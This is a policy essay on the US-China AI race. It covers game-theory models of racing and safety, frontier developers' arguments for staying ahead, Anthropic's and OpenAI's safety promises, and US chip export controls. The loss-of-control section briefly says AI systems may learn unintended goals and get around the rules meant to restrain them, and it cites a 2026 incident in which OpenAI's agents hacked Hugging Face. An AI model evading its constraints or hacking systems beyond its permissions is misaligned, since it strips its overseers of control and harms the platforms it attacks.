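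China's regulations also suggest that its government does not put speed in AI above everything else. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and Abiri reports that the required security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. A government that thought every month was decisive would probably have let Baidu release it without waiting.

There is evidence on the other side. Anthropic says Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models private. Moonshot's promise to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro is a counterexample, though we can't infer what the government wants from one company's release. The head of Alibaba has called AGI the company's main objective. The Associated Press says both countries are still racing even as they express concerns.

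Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a "race". China is plainly competing to build better models and would like to catch up. There is much less evidence that its government is putting AGI before everything else, as the stricter definition requires. Public statements can't rule out secret programmes, but the competition we can see justifies much less in response than an all-out pursuit of AGI would.

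### What follows if a rival might race

The case for racing resembles a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the dilemma and then revise it in three steps. The numbers below are one side's payoffs, meaning how good each outcome is for that side, and the other side's payoffs mirror them.

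| | Neither races | Only we race | Only they race | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Counting catastrophic risks in full | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubting a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the top row we should race whatever they do, since 4 is better than 3 and 2 is better than 0. In the bottom row we should race only if they do, because if they hold back, we get 5 by holding back too and only 3 by racing. Game theorists call the bottom-row game a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag together but go after hares if they don't trust one another.

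In a stag hunt, each side's best choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to race. With the numbers in the bottom row, holding back is better if that probability is below two-thirds. But the philosophers intend only the order of the numbers to matter, and the threshold depends on their size. If being left behind were worth −10 instead of 0, the order would stay the same, but holding back would be better only below about 15 per cent. Two people who agree about everything else can therefore disagree about racing because one fears Chinese domination more.

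The opposite change is possible too. A race between two countries might end in human extinction, which could be worse than living under a rival's dominance. If so, holding back would be better even when the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave this question open.

If the United States races, it also raises the odds that China will, because Chinese leaders then have more reason to fear an American victory and less reason to believe that both sides could show restraint. Americans who race because they assume China will may help make that assumption true.

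### Losing, war and loss of control

Rendall and his co-authors describe three dangers in a race, the most obvious being that the United States might lose. A government that says the winner will dominate everyone else should be reluctant to start a race it might lose.

A race could also cause a war. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and some governments may be tempted to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear missiles. AI capabilities are also much harder to count than planes, so each side might believe it would win. If one side seemed about to gain the power to destroy the other's nuclear weapons, the weaker side might attack while it still could. Some experts think countermeasures would protect those weapons, but fear of losing them could be enough to prompt an attack.

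Such an attack may be unlikely, because many leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction and because both the United States and China have nuclear weapons, which make attacking either country extremely dangerous. Taiwan adds to the risk, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American lead to deter aggression. It might, once the United States had it, but as Bauschard points out, China might see a lead that is still growing as "a closing window".

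Unlike past arms races, a race to build AI carries the risk that people will lose control of the technology itself. A system may learn a goal its developers never intended, and a capable system may get around the rules meant to restrain it. Rendall and his co-authors cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Racing makes loss of control more likely because it leaves researchers less time to study each generation of models. If development goes twice as fast, they have half as long with each generation before a more powerful one replaces it.

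Supporters of racing answer that safety researchers need advanced models to study, and that those models may soon do safety research themselves. Both points are reasonable. But testing that shows a model is too dangerous to release helps only if the developer is willing to stop, and a race makes stopping harder. Better models also can't do much to speed up a treaty or a public debate.

These dangers matter for Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument, which Anthropic's paper partly repeats, that a leader could use some of its lead to work on safety. The argument holds only if the United States gains a large lead without provoking an attack and then uses the time as promised. Rendall and his co-authors think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligent system would have the right goals. A government that wants credit for the safety its lead would bring should say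 in advance what it would stop to test and for how long.

### Giving up regulation to go faster

Some people who want their country to lead also want it to regulate AI less. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". It makes sense only if regulation slows development, if the speed gained by loosening it produces a lasting lead, and if that lead adds more to security than weaker safeguards take away. He doubts all three claims.

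His evidence against a lasting lead includes the narrowing gap in scores during 2024 and the falling cost of AI. The price of running a model at a given level of performance fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, which made it easier for rivals to follow. This shows that leads had not lasted up to early 2025, but later ones might, particularly if AI starts doing most of the research.

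Abiri draws mainly on other industries to assess whether rules slow innovation. British financial companies that tested products under a regulator's supervision got permission to sell them 40 per cent faster than usual. In the United States, the median time for reviewing a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process and gave the regulator more money. These cases show that good procedures are faster than bad ones, but not that a supervised company moves faster than an unsupervised one, which is the comparison that matters to someone in a hurry. Abiri accepts that bad rules can be expensive, citing American banking reforms that cost the industry more than $50 billion a year.

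Abiri's argument about security is stronger. A country that drops safety rules gets models sooner, but criminals and foreign governments may soon have similar models, and the country will have fewer safeguards against them. If its rivals drop their rules in response, everyone is in more danger and nobody is further ahead. Abiri calls this "mutually assured deregulation". Anthropic doesn't ask for deregulation in its paper, and one of its reasons for wanting a lead is that close competition discourages governments from regulating. So Abiri's argument counts most against companies and politicians who propose weaker rules as a way to gain a lead.

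### A model of two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how competition affects safety. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly rather than causing a disaster.

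A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its *enmity*, written *e*. Enmity measures how strongly a team prefers its own victory to a rival's. At 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity is close to competitive priority and need not involve hatred.

Suppose there are two teams, both know that one is ahead by 0.25, and enmity is 1, so each places no value on the other's victory. If the leader chooses full safety, the other team can win by lowering its own safety to just under 0.75. It will do so, because it prefers a nearly 75 per cent chance of success to its rival's victory. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety too, and both teams keep cutting until the leader's safety is 0.25. The other team could then overtake only by abandoning safety completely, which would make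 disaster certain, so it has nothing to gain and stops.

With enmity of 0.5, the contest stops sooner. When the leader's safety is 0.5, the other team could win with a safety level of 0.25, which is worth 0.25 to it. Letting the leader win gives it a 50 per cent chance of a success that it values at 0.5, which is also worth 0.25, so it has no reason to lower its safety level to win.

The general rule follows in the same way. If the leader's safety is *s* and its advantage is Δ, overtaking is worth *s* − Δ to the other team, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*. The leader's safety is therefore Δ/*e*, capped at 1, which is the paper's result.

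| Leader's advantage | Safety when enmity is 1 | Safety when enmity is 0.5 | Safety when enmity is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The model supports Anthropic's claim that a clear leader can be more careful, because safety rises with the size of the lead. It also supports Anthropic's critics, because halving enmity raises safety as much as doubling the lead. The way a country pursues a larger lead can also undo the benefit. If it raises its lead from 0.25 to 0.4 but makes its rival so fearful that enmity on both sides rises from 0.5 to 1, safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

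The 93 days can't be put into the formula directly, because the formula measures a lead relative to the time a developer would save by abandoning all precautions. If that would save a year, a three-month lead is an advantage of 0.25, but if it would save only three months, the same lead is an advantage of 1, which is enough for full safety. Abiri's claim that regulation causes little delay would be good news if it were true of AI safety work in general, since even a small lead would then leave room for precautions.

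### Information, numbers and what the model omits

Knowing more can make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. For two teams whose capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
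|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because a team then can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would win it the race. Public rankings of AI models give teams some of that information. But secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to trust each other, and distrust may increase enmity.

More teams usually make disaster more likely. With enmity of 0.5 and full information, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster in this example from 42 per cent to 67 per cent. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. If capabilities range from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 1, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two such teams and about 1 per cent with five. Only weak teams cut corners in these conditions, and a weak team is less likely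 to win against four others than against one.

ChinAI quotes this exception as a reason to doubt that a large American lead would be safer. The quotation is accurate, but the exception concerns the number of teams, not the size of the lead. The model implies that a larger lead is safer when teams know one another's capabilities, other things being equal.

Ding could make a better case from what the model leaves out. It has one race with one winner, whereas developers release new AI models every few months. Capabilities are fixed, so nobody can steal an AI model, bomb a data centre or start a war. Every team has the same level of enmity and knows exactly how much risk it is taking, and full precautions always work. The paper suggests adding uncertainty, unequal enmity and changes over time. As it stands, the model can show whether a larger lead or greater enmity raises or lowers the risk,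 but its percentages are not forecasts for the United States and China.

It also includes only the teams' preferences. People in a country with no team would suffer in a disaster too, and many of them may not mind which team succeeds. They would want the winner to choose full safety every time, so whenever enmity between the teams lowers safety, they face a greater risk of disaster because of a preference they don't share.

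## Judging a developer's case for staying ahead

Frontier developers often justify competing by saying that they are safer than their rivals. This reason is impartial, but it is also convenient for a company that hopes to earn a great deal of money.

OpenAI began with a version of it. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign over OpenAI's restructuring, quotes an early email by one of its founders. He doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic, which they wanted to be more careful. Each new company added a competitor, and the careful newcomer in one version of the argument became the careless rival in the next. This doesn't refute the argument, but it is a good reason to check the steps:

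1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not we build it.
2. We are more careful than the developers who would otherwise lead.
3. Being at the front gives us influence over rivals and governments.
4. So we should compete to stay at the front.

### What each step needs

The first step holds only if somebody will build powerful AI and the developer's own work does not bring it much closer. Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and led a research infrastructure team there, thinks the company failed the second condition. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) argues that Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier, by giving Chinese developers better models to distil, and by pushing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself. Rivals' internal plans would help test this claim by showing whether they moved launches to earlier dates after a new Claude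 model came out. But nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, so the answer will always involve some guessing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless, so Anthropic looks for "a middle way". This is a reason for democracies to build AI. To justify its own part, Anthropic has to show that it improves on OpenAI and Google, which would have carried on if it alone had stayed out.

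In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk from building AI depends on how developers train their models, what safeguards they add and whether they will hold a model back. He rejects the idea that it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, developers can reduce the risk by taking care, and a developer's past decisions are evidence of how much care it takes.

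The release of Mythos is Anthropic's best evidence in its case for staying ahead. According to *“I take responsibility”* (Constantin, 2026), the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei said Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. By October, Anthropic reported that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so the lead it gave up had some value.

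The delay shows that Anthropic can be careful, but the argument holds only if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. To establish that, someone outside the companies would have to examine all of them in the same way. Amodei has proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and in September he committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for the others. If the others follow, the second step will be much easier to check.

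Until then, a developer's low opinion of its rivals deserves some suspicion, even when it is sincere. Zarkesh points out that Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier partly by saying that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead, so the better it thinks of OpenAI, the harder it is to defend its own speed. He felt this himself, and was unsettled by the thought that work he was proud of might have done harm. He also thinks Anthropic's view of its rivals may be out of date. OpenAI recently published figures on how well its base models predict text, which developers normally guard closely, with no assurance that competitors would do the same. Zarkesh considers this a real act of good faith, though he allows that OpenAI may expect to benefit from rules based on those figures.

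The third step requires rivals to copy a leading company's precautions, and the benefit has to outweigh the pressure the company puts on them. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and says it works far better when the company practising it is at the frontier. Evidence for it would be specific precautions that rivals adopted after Anthropic did and would not have adopted otherwise. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long criticism of the company, grants in its outline that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' practices. But when a company known for caution weakens a commitment, rivals can copy that just as easily.

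Even if the first three steps are true, being at the front doesn't require being first. Anthropic has sometimes claimed that it does. After accords on AI at the White House, it commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI criticised this remark (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*), and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better. If the remark were true, every developer that cared about safety would have to compete for first place, and all but one would fail.

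A developer could guard against this drift by saying beforehand what would make it slow down. In Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. Each change may have had good reasons, but the argument stayed the same even though the position changed a great deal.

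### Putting numbers on the argument

A small change in assumptions can determine whether a company that enters the AI race to reduce risk actually does so, as an invented example shows. Suppose that without the company, the chance of AI causing a catastrophe is 10 per cent. If the company enters, it has a 40 per cent chance of leading, in which case its care would lower the risk to 6 per cent. There is a 60 per cent chance that a rival leads instead, and because the extra competition has hurried that rival, the risk is then 12 per cent. The overall risk is 0.4 × 6% + 0.6 × 12% = 9.6%, so entering helps slightly. If the hurry raises the rival's risk to 13 per cent, the overall risk is 10.2 per cent, and entering makes a catastrophe more likely.

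| With the company's chance of leading at 40% | Risk if it leads | Risk if a rival leads | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival hurries a little | 6% | 12% | 9.6% |
| The rival hurries more | 6% | 13% | 10.2% |
| The company is less careful than it thinks | 8% | 12% | 10.4% |
| The rival copies its precautions | 6% | 9% | 7.8% |

The third row matters because companies tend to judge themselves favourably. If the rival's risk is 12 per cent, entering is worthwhile only while the company's own risk is no higher than 7 per cent, and nobody can currently measure such risks to within a percentage point.

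Judging by the fourth row, influencing a rival could reduce risk more than winning would. Lowering the rival's risk from 12 to 9 per cent cuts the total risk by 1.8 percentage points. Raising the company's chance of leading from 40 to 60 per cent, with the rival still at 12 per cent, would cut it by only 1.2. A developer that believed these numbers would give up some of its chance of leading if doing so made its rivals noticeably safer.

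A company already in the market faces a different choice. If it left and the rival stayed as hurried as before, the risk in the second row would rise from 10.2 to 13 per cent. So staying can be right even if entering was wrong. The company should still be slow to take comfort from this, because it helped create the danger it now reduces, and it can stay while doing less to hurry everyone.

All the totals in the table are terrible. No regulator would license an airliner that crashed on about one flight in ten just because the competing model crashed slightly more often. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares asks whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone's life because you think you can do it more safely than the competition. He isn't confident of the answer, but he argues that anyone who takes on this task has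 an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that seem to require it. In the example, that means working to bring down the 10 per cent for everybody, which a choice between 9.6 and 10 barely changes.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

A developer that wants the safest company to win should be prepared to lose to a safer one. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

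Few promises would show more clearly than this one that a company's reason is impartial, because it applies the name-swapping test to OpenAI itself. Its weakness is that OpenAI judges whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to trigger the promise, and stands to lose an enormous amount of money by saying yes. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote in June 2026 that "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" was likely if current trends lasted another year or two. If OpenAI agreed with that forecast and considered Anthropic careful, it would be hard to explain why the promise was still far from being triggered. OpenAI can avoid this problem by disagreeing with either judgement.

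It is also doubtful whether the promise still holds. After OpenAI restructured in 2025, Not For Private Gain's *November Update* listed the promise as surviving with the rest of the Charter. But in April 2026 OpenAI published new guiding principles that omit it, and index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reads them as putting competitiveness first if necessary. The Charter was still on the company's website in June. Omitting a promise from a newer document doesn't cancel it, but OpenAI could have reaffirmed it in one sentence, so a rival would be unwise to rely on it now.

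### Anthropic's promises about competitors

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training a model past a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the model was safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The replacement makes the company's duty to delay depend on where its competitors stand. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Its promises about competitors apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or whose work doubles the rate of AI progress.

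| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
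| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these promises requires a delay when a careless competitor is about as advanced as Anthropic. But under the "better us" argument, Anthropic's reason for competing is that a careless competitor is close behind, so its duty to delay lapses in that same situation.

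Anthropic argues in its defence that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace. The invented example supports this, since a careful company that drops out leaves the rival in front. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in situations its promises don't cover. But if two developers adopt the same policy and each believes the other is careless, neither has to delay, even if both would gladly do so together. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in, so a mistaken opinion of a rival could be enough to free it from having to delay.

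The promise to delay also holds only while the developer is ahead. CA23 predicts that Anthropic will have less than a month of lead to use for alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. If that is right, the first promise in the table would mean a delay of a few weeks.

How serious the change is depends on what the old pledge was worth. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company did not lower any existing safeguard, but moved some future ones, including level 4 on the five-level scale of security against hackers, into recommendations for the whole industry. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. A pledge to stop regardless of what rivals do is valuable because it holds even when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage,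 and Anthropic withdrew this one as that moment approached. It is still better for the company to state a condition openly than to keep a pledge on paper that it would not honour.

The policy has had some effect since then. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy shortly before selling shares to the public.

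### Putting a country first

Companies argue for putting their country first, as well as themselves. Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that AI companies "have a responsibility to put America's national security first" (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025). He gave the example of Anthropic's restrictions on who can use its services. Anthropic already refused customers in regions such as China, and in September 2025 it also began refusing companies anywhere whose majority owners were based in those regions. He said no other frontier developer had gone so far.

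Chhabra gave senators a partial reason, American security, and an impartial one: the leading country will influence whether AI promotes democracy or repression. These reasons can conflict with each other and with "better us". If a French developer were the most careful in the world, a company that wanted the safest developer to lead would have to support it, while a company that put American security first might not. A company that uses both arguments should say which takes priority. In Anthropic's favour, Chhabra urged the government to use the best work of all American frontier developers, which would also help Anthropic's domestic competitors.

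The ban itself is withholding, which is easier to defend than hindering. Anthropic gave up revenue, and customers can buy from someone else. But ownership is a crude test. It excludes a Chinese-owned maker of hospital software in Singapore, even if the company has done nothing wrong, and allows an American-owned company that helps a foreign police force track dissidents. Anthropic could answer that it can't investigate every customer, and that a parent company might pass on its subsidiary's access. That is a good reason to refuse access to a model that can break into power stations, but a weaker one for a model that writes invoices, especially if the customer would accept inspections.

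The ban also shows that Anthropic doesn't always accept "someone else will do it anyway" as a reason to act. It turned away Chinese-owned companies even though they could go to its competitors. Anthropic can explain the difference by saying that it can lose some customers and stay at the frontier, but couldn't stay there without building models. But its case then depends even more on the third step, because only the influence that comes from being at the frontier justifies building something so dangerous.

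### Distillation and other people's work

Chhabra complained to the senators that Chinese developers use distillation to "freeload" on American companies' investment and extract their trade secrets. In ChinAI, Ding answers that a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating half a million books may not be the right one to complain.

Ding's answer limits the principles that Anthropic can appeal to, but it doesn't show that distillation is acceptable, since a company that has wronged others can still be wronged itself. "Nobody may train a model on other people's work without permission" would prohibit both distillation and much of the training behind today's leading models. "Anyone may learn from work they obtained honestly" is more favorable to developers. It would allow a company to train on books it bought, though not on books it pirated, and it would prohibit distillation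 only when the copier opened false accounts or broke an agreement.

A developer might instead say that a distilled copy competes directly with the original model, whereas a language model doesn't replace a novel. Novelists may accept this, but translators and illustrators have less reason to, because they have seen customers turn to AI for work they used to do. And if the wrong is taking someone's investment without paying, the obvious remedy is payment, which is how the dispute over the books ended.

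Safety is a better reason to object to copying. A copy that keeps a model's ability to find software flaws but loses its safeguards puts hospital patients and bank customers in danger, and they deserve protection whether or not the original developer has behaved well. A company that gives this reason has to apply it to everyone. It should object just as strongly when an American start-up copies a dangerous ability without safeguards, and it has no safety reason to object when a student in Shanghai uses Claude's answers to train a spelling checker. Ding cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who warns that Anthropic's broad language about distillation could hurt developers in the United States.

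### Replies to the charge of self-interest

OpenAI's reply is about who controls the company. During its restructuring, it announced that its nonprofit would stay in control and receive a stake worth more than $100 billion, and that the mission of benefiting all of humanity would always guide decisions about safety. The nonprofit can restrain managers who care only about profit, but a stake that large also gives it a financial reason to think that the company winning is good for humanity.

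Amodei's reply is about Anthropic's conduct. In October 2026 Calvin listed nine reasons to doubt that the company lives up to its principles, among them deals for $500 billion of computing capacity, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the weaker scaling policy. Amodei called some of these ordinary business, defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility, and accepted that the company had handled three other matters badly. He then listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money: delaying Mythos, supporting California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, refusing Chinese-owned customers, and making its safeguards against biological weapons so strict that rivals use them as a selling point against it.

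Amodei thinks that commercial success makes Anthropic's example more persuasive, so almost anything profitable can count as serving safety. We therefore learn little from comparing the lengths of the lists, and should look instead at decisions where profit and safety conflict. The delay to Mythos looks like one. Mowshowitz agrees that the sacrifices were expensive and sees no nefarious scheme behind them, but he thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to make them. For example, a company might hold back a hacking tool because it wants to protect hospitals or because it fears being blamed when one shuts down.

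Amodei also answers the charge of *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. He wants the law to require outside testing of the largest models and let the government block dangerous ones. These rules would apply to Anthropic as well as its rivals and exempt small developers, though a newcomer would face the same costs once it grew. A company's support for a strict rule is good evidence of sincerity if the company still supports the rule during drafting, when companies lobby over the details.

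The evidence on Anthropic's conduct in the autumn of 2026 was mixed. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's finding that the company was developing AI twice as quickly as a year earlier, despite Amodei's calls to slow down. At the end of the month, Anthropic delayed training its next model. Zarkesh has doubts about the company, but thinks it deserves a great deal of credit for the delay. Anthropic will face a harder test if a rival uses such a delay to overtake it.

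## Judging a government's limits on a rival's access to chips and models

Anthropic can refuse to serve Chinese-owned companies, but it can't stop others from serving them. The US government can, through export controls. These controls are the clearest case of hindering a rival in AI because they block deals between willing buyers and sellers, sometimes when neither is American.

### How the controls work

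Only a few companies can supply what a frontier AI chip requires. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading chips. TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines from the Dutch company ASML, and South Korean companies supply most of the *high-bandwidth memory*, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Nearly all of this work uses some American technology, which gives the US government power over foreign companies.

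An American exporter needs a licence from the Commerce Department to send a listed chip or machine to China. Under the *foreign direct product rule*, a foreign company may need one too if it used certain American technology or equipment to make the item, even if the item never enters the United States. Exporters also need a licence to send even fairly ordinary technology to foreign organisations on the department's Entity List, such as Huawei. Officials review some applications case by case and others under a *presumption of denial*, which means they refuse unless the exporter gives them a strong reason not to.

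Controls on chipmaking machines take longer to work than controls on chips, but they are harder to evade. A smuggler can carry chips in a suitcase, whereas an advanced lithography machine, which prints circuits onto silicon, is the size of a bus and needs the manufacturer's engineers to keep it running. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, partly because of American pressure.

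### Four years of changes

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Biden administration requires licences to send China the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Nvidia designs slower versions for Chinese customers |
| October 2023 | New limits cover the slower versions too. Nvidia designs a weaker chip, the H20 |
| December 2024 | The controls extend to high-bandwidth memory |
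| April to August 2025 | The Trump administration blocks the H20, then agrees to allow it in return for 15 per cent of the revenue |
| January 2026 | The administration agrees to consider sales of the H200, a much stronger chip |
| June 2026 | The Commerce Department applies export controls to two of Anthropic's models |
| November 2026 | A new rule covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries |

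The H200 decision reversed the direction of the earlier changes. Officials used to presume that they would refuse such sales. Roy (2026) reports in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that they now review them case by case. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, exporters must certify that American buyers have enough supply, have an independent US laboratory test the chips, and check who will use them, including remotely.

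Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that sales from third countries still face a presumption of denial. Trump also put a 25 per cent duty on US imports of certain advanced chips, unless they help to build up American industry. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to pass through an American laboratory before it can go to Shanghai, and the US government can collect the duty when the chip enters the United States.

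China may not want the chips on these terms. Roy reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said China was rejecting the H200.

### What has happened to compute

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Even Huawei's best chip does only about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Measured in H100s, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

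The difference shows in the size of data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) puts the site at about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, which implies that Colossus 2 has the power of more than a million H100s. According to Epoch AI's records, the world's largest site in August 2024 was about as powerful as Horinger is now, and the capacity of the largest site has since doubled every seven months. Horinger should reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

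American controls explain a good deal of the gap between Huawei and Nvidia, though not all of it, since Nvidia was far ahead before they began. Epoch AI identifies memory as Huawei's tightest limit in 2026. The company has been using up foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and with Chinese memory alone its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Without ASML's best machines, Huawei's manufacturing partner fits only half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does. Epoch AI's figures make it very hard to believe a Huawei executive's 2025 claim, reported in Geopolitechs' *Huawei-Led Chinese Domestic Chip Firms largely Overcome U.S. Compute Curbs*, that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs.

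Raschka put the best Chinese open-weight model only 93 days behind the best closed ones, which is more puzzling. The gap is small partly because Chinese developers don't rely on Huawei alone. They also have Nvidia chips that they bought earlier, smuggled in or rented abroad, and they can copy some abilities by distillation. Chips made this year will also mostly train and run later models, so the shortage may not have had its full effect yet. Anyone who says the controls work should therefore specify whether they mean that China has fewer chips, which is true, or that it has much worse models, which so far isn't true.

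### A proportionality test

Courts in Germany, Canada and many other countries use a *proportionality test* to decide whether a government may restrict a right. They ask whether the restriction has a legitimate aim, whether it helps achieve that aim, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the benefit is worth the harm. Nobody in China has a legal right to an American chip, but the same four questions help settle whether the people burdened by a control could reasonably object to it.

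Supporters of the chip controls have two very different aims. One is to deny China's armed forces and security agencies tools for hacking, weapons design and repression. The other is to keep China's whole economy behind. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that in some technologies the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible", which could refer to either aim.

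A cancer researcher in Chengdu can accept the military aim, even if she suffers from the shortage, because her loss is a side effect of protecting other people. If the aim is to hold back China's economy, her loss is intended, and she has good reason to object. The argument that slowing China's growth is self-defence, because a rich economy pays for a strong army, would also justify keeping fertiliser and medicines from China.

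The official reasons for selling the H200 also include a commercial aim. Jeffrey Kessler, who is in charge of export controls, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". That may be a good reason to sell a harmless product, but if the chip is dangerous in the wrong hands, a 25 per cent duty doesn't reduce the danger.

Export controls on chips are poorly suited to limiting a rival's military. Suppose China has 800,000 chips and its armed forces want 40,000. If controls halve the supply, the armed forces still take their 40,000, leaving everyone else with 360,000 chips instead of 760,000. A general shortage hurts the lowest-priority users first, and a government that fears war won't put its army in that group. Controls could reduce the army's supply only by making the shortage extreme, which would be far worse for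 civilians.

The controls are better suited to dangers that require many chips. Training a frontier model takes many chips, and so does running thousands of copies of it at once to look for software flaws. Even then, the controls only delay the danger, because models become cheaper to train and run. A delay of a few months could still help the people who repair software, as the Firefox developers' work with Mythos suggests.

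Whether broad limits are necessary depends on whether narrower ones would work. The mildest alternative is to refuse only military buyers and the companies that supply them. These buyers can get around a refusal by setting up subsidiaries, so in September 2025 the US government adopted a rule to prevent that. According to Cui, in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, the rule extended the restrictions on listed organisations to any company in which they together held at least half of the shares. Six weeks later, the government suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce. It kept the limits that affect everybody while suspending one aimed at particular buyers, which weakens its claim that narrower limits would not be enough.

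Renting out remote access to chips is another alternative to banning their sale. A data centre can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, but a seller can't take back a chip it has shipped to China. An operator can't easily see what a customer's program does, but it can see whether the customer is using 50 chips or 50,000. So a licensing system for remote access could let hospitals and universities rent modest amounts while blocking large training runs. The November rule could be milder than a ban on selling chips if US officials use it this way, but if they refuse nearly everyone, it closes off the best alternative to such a ban.

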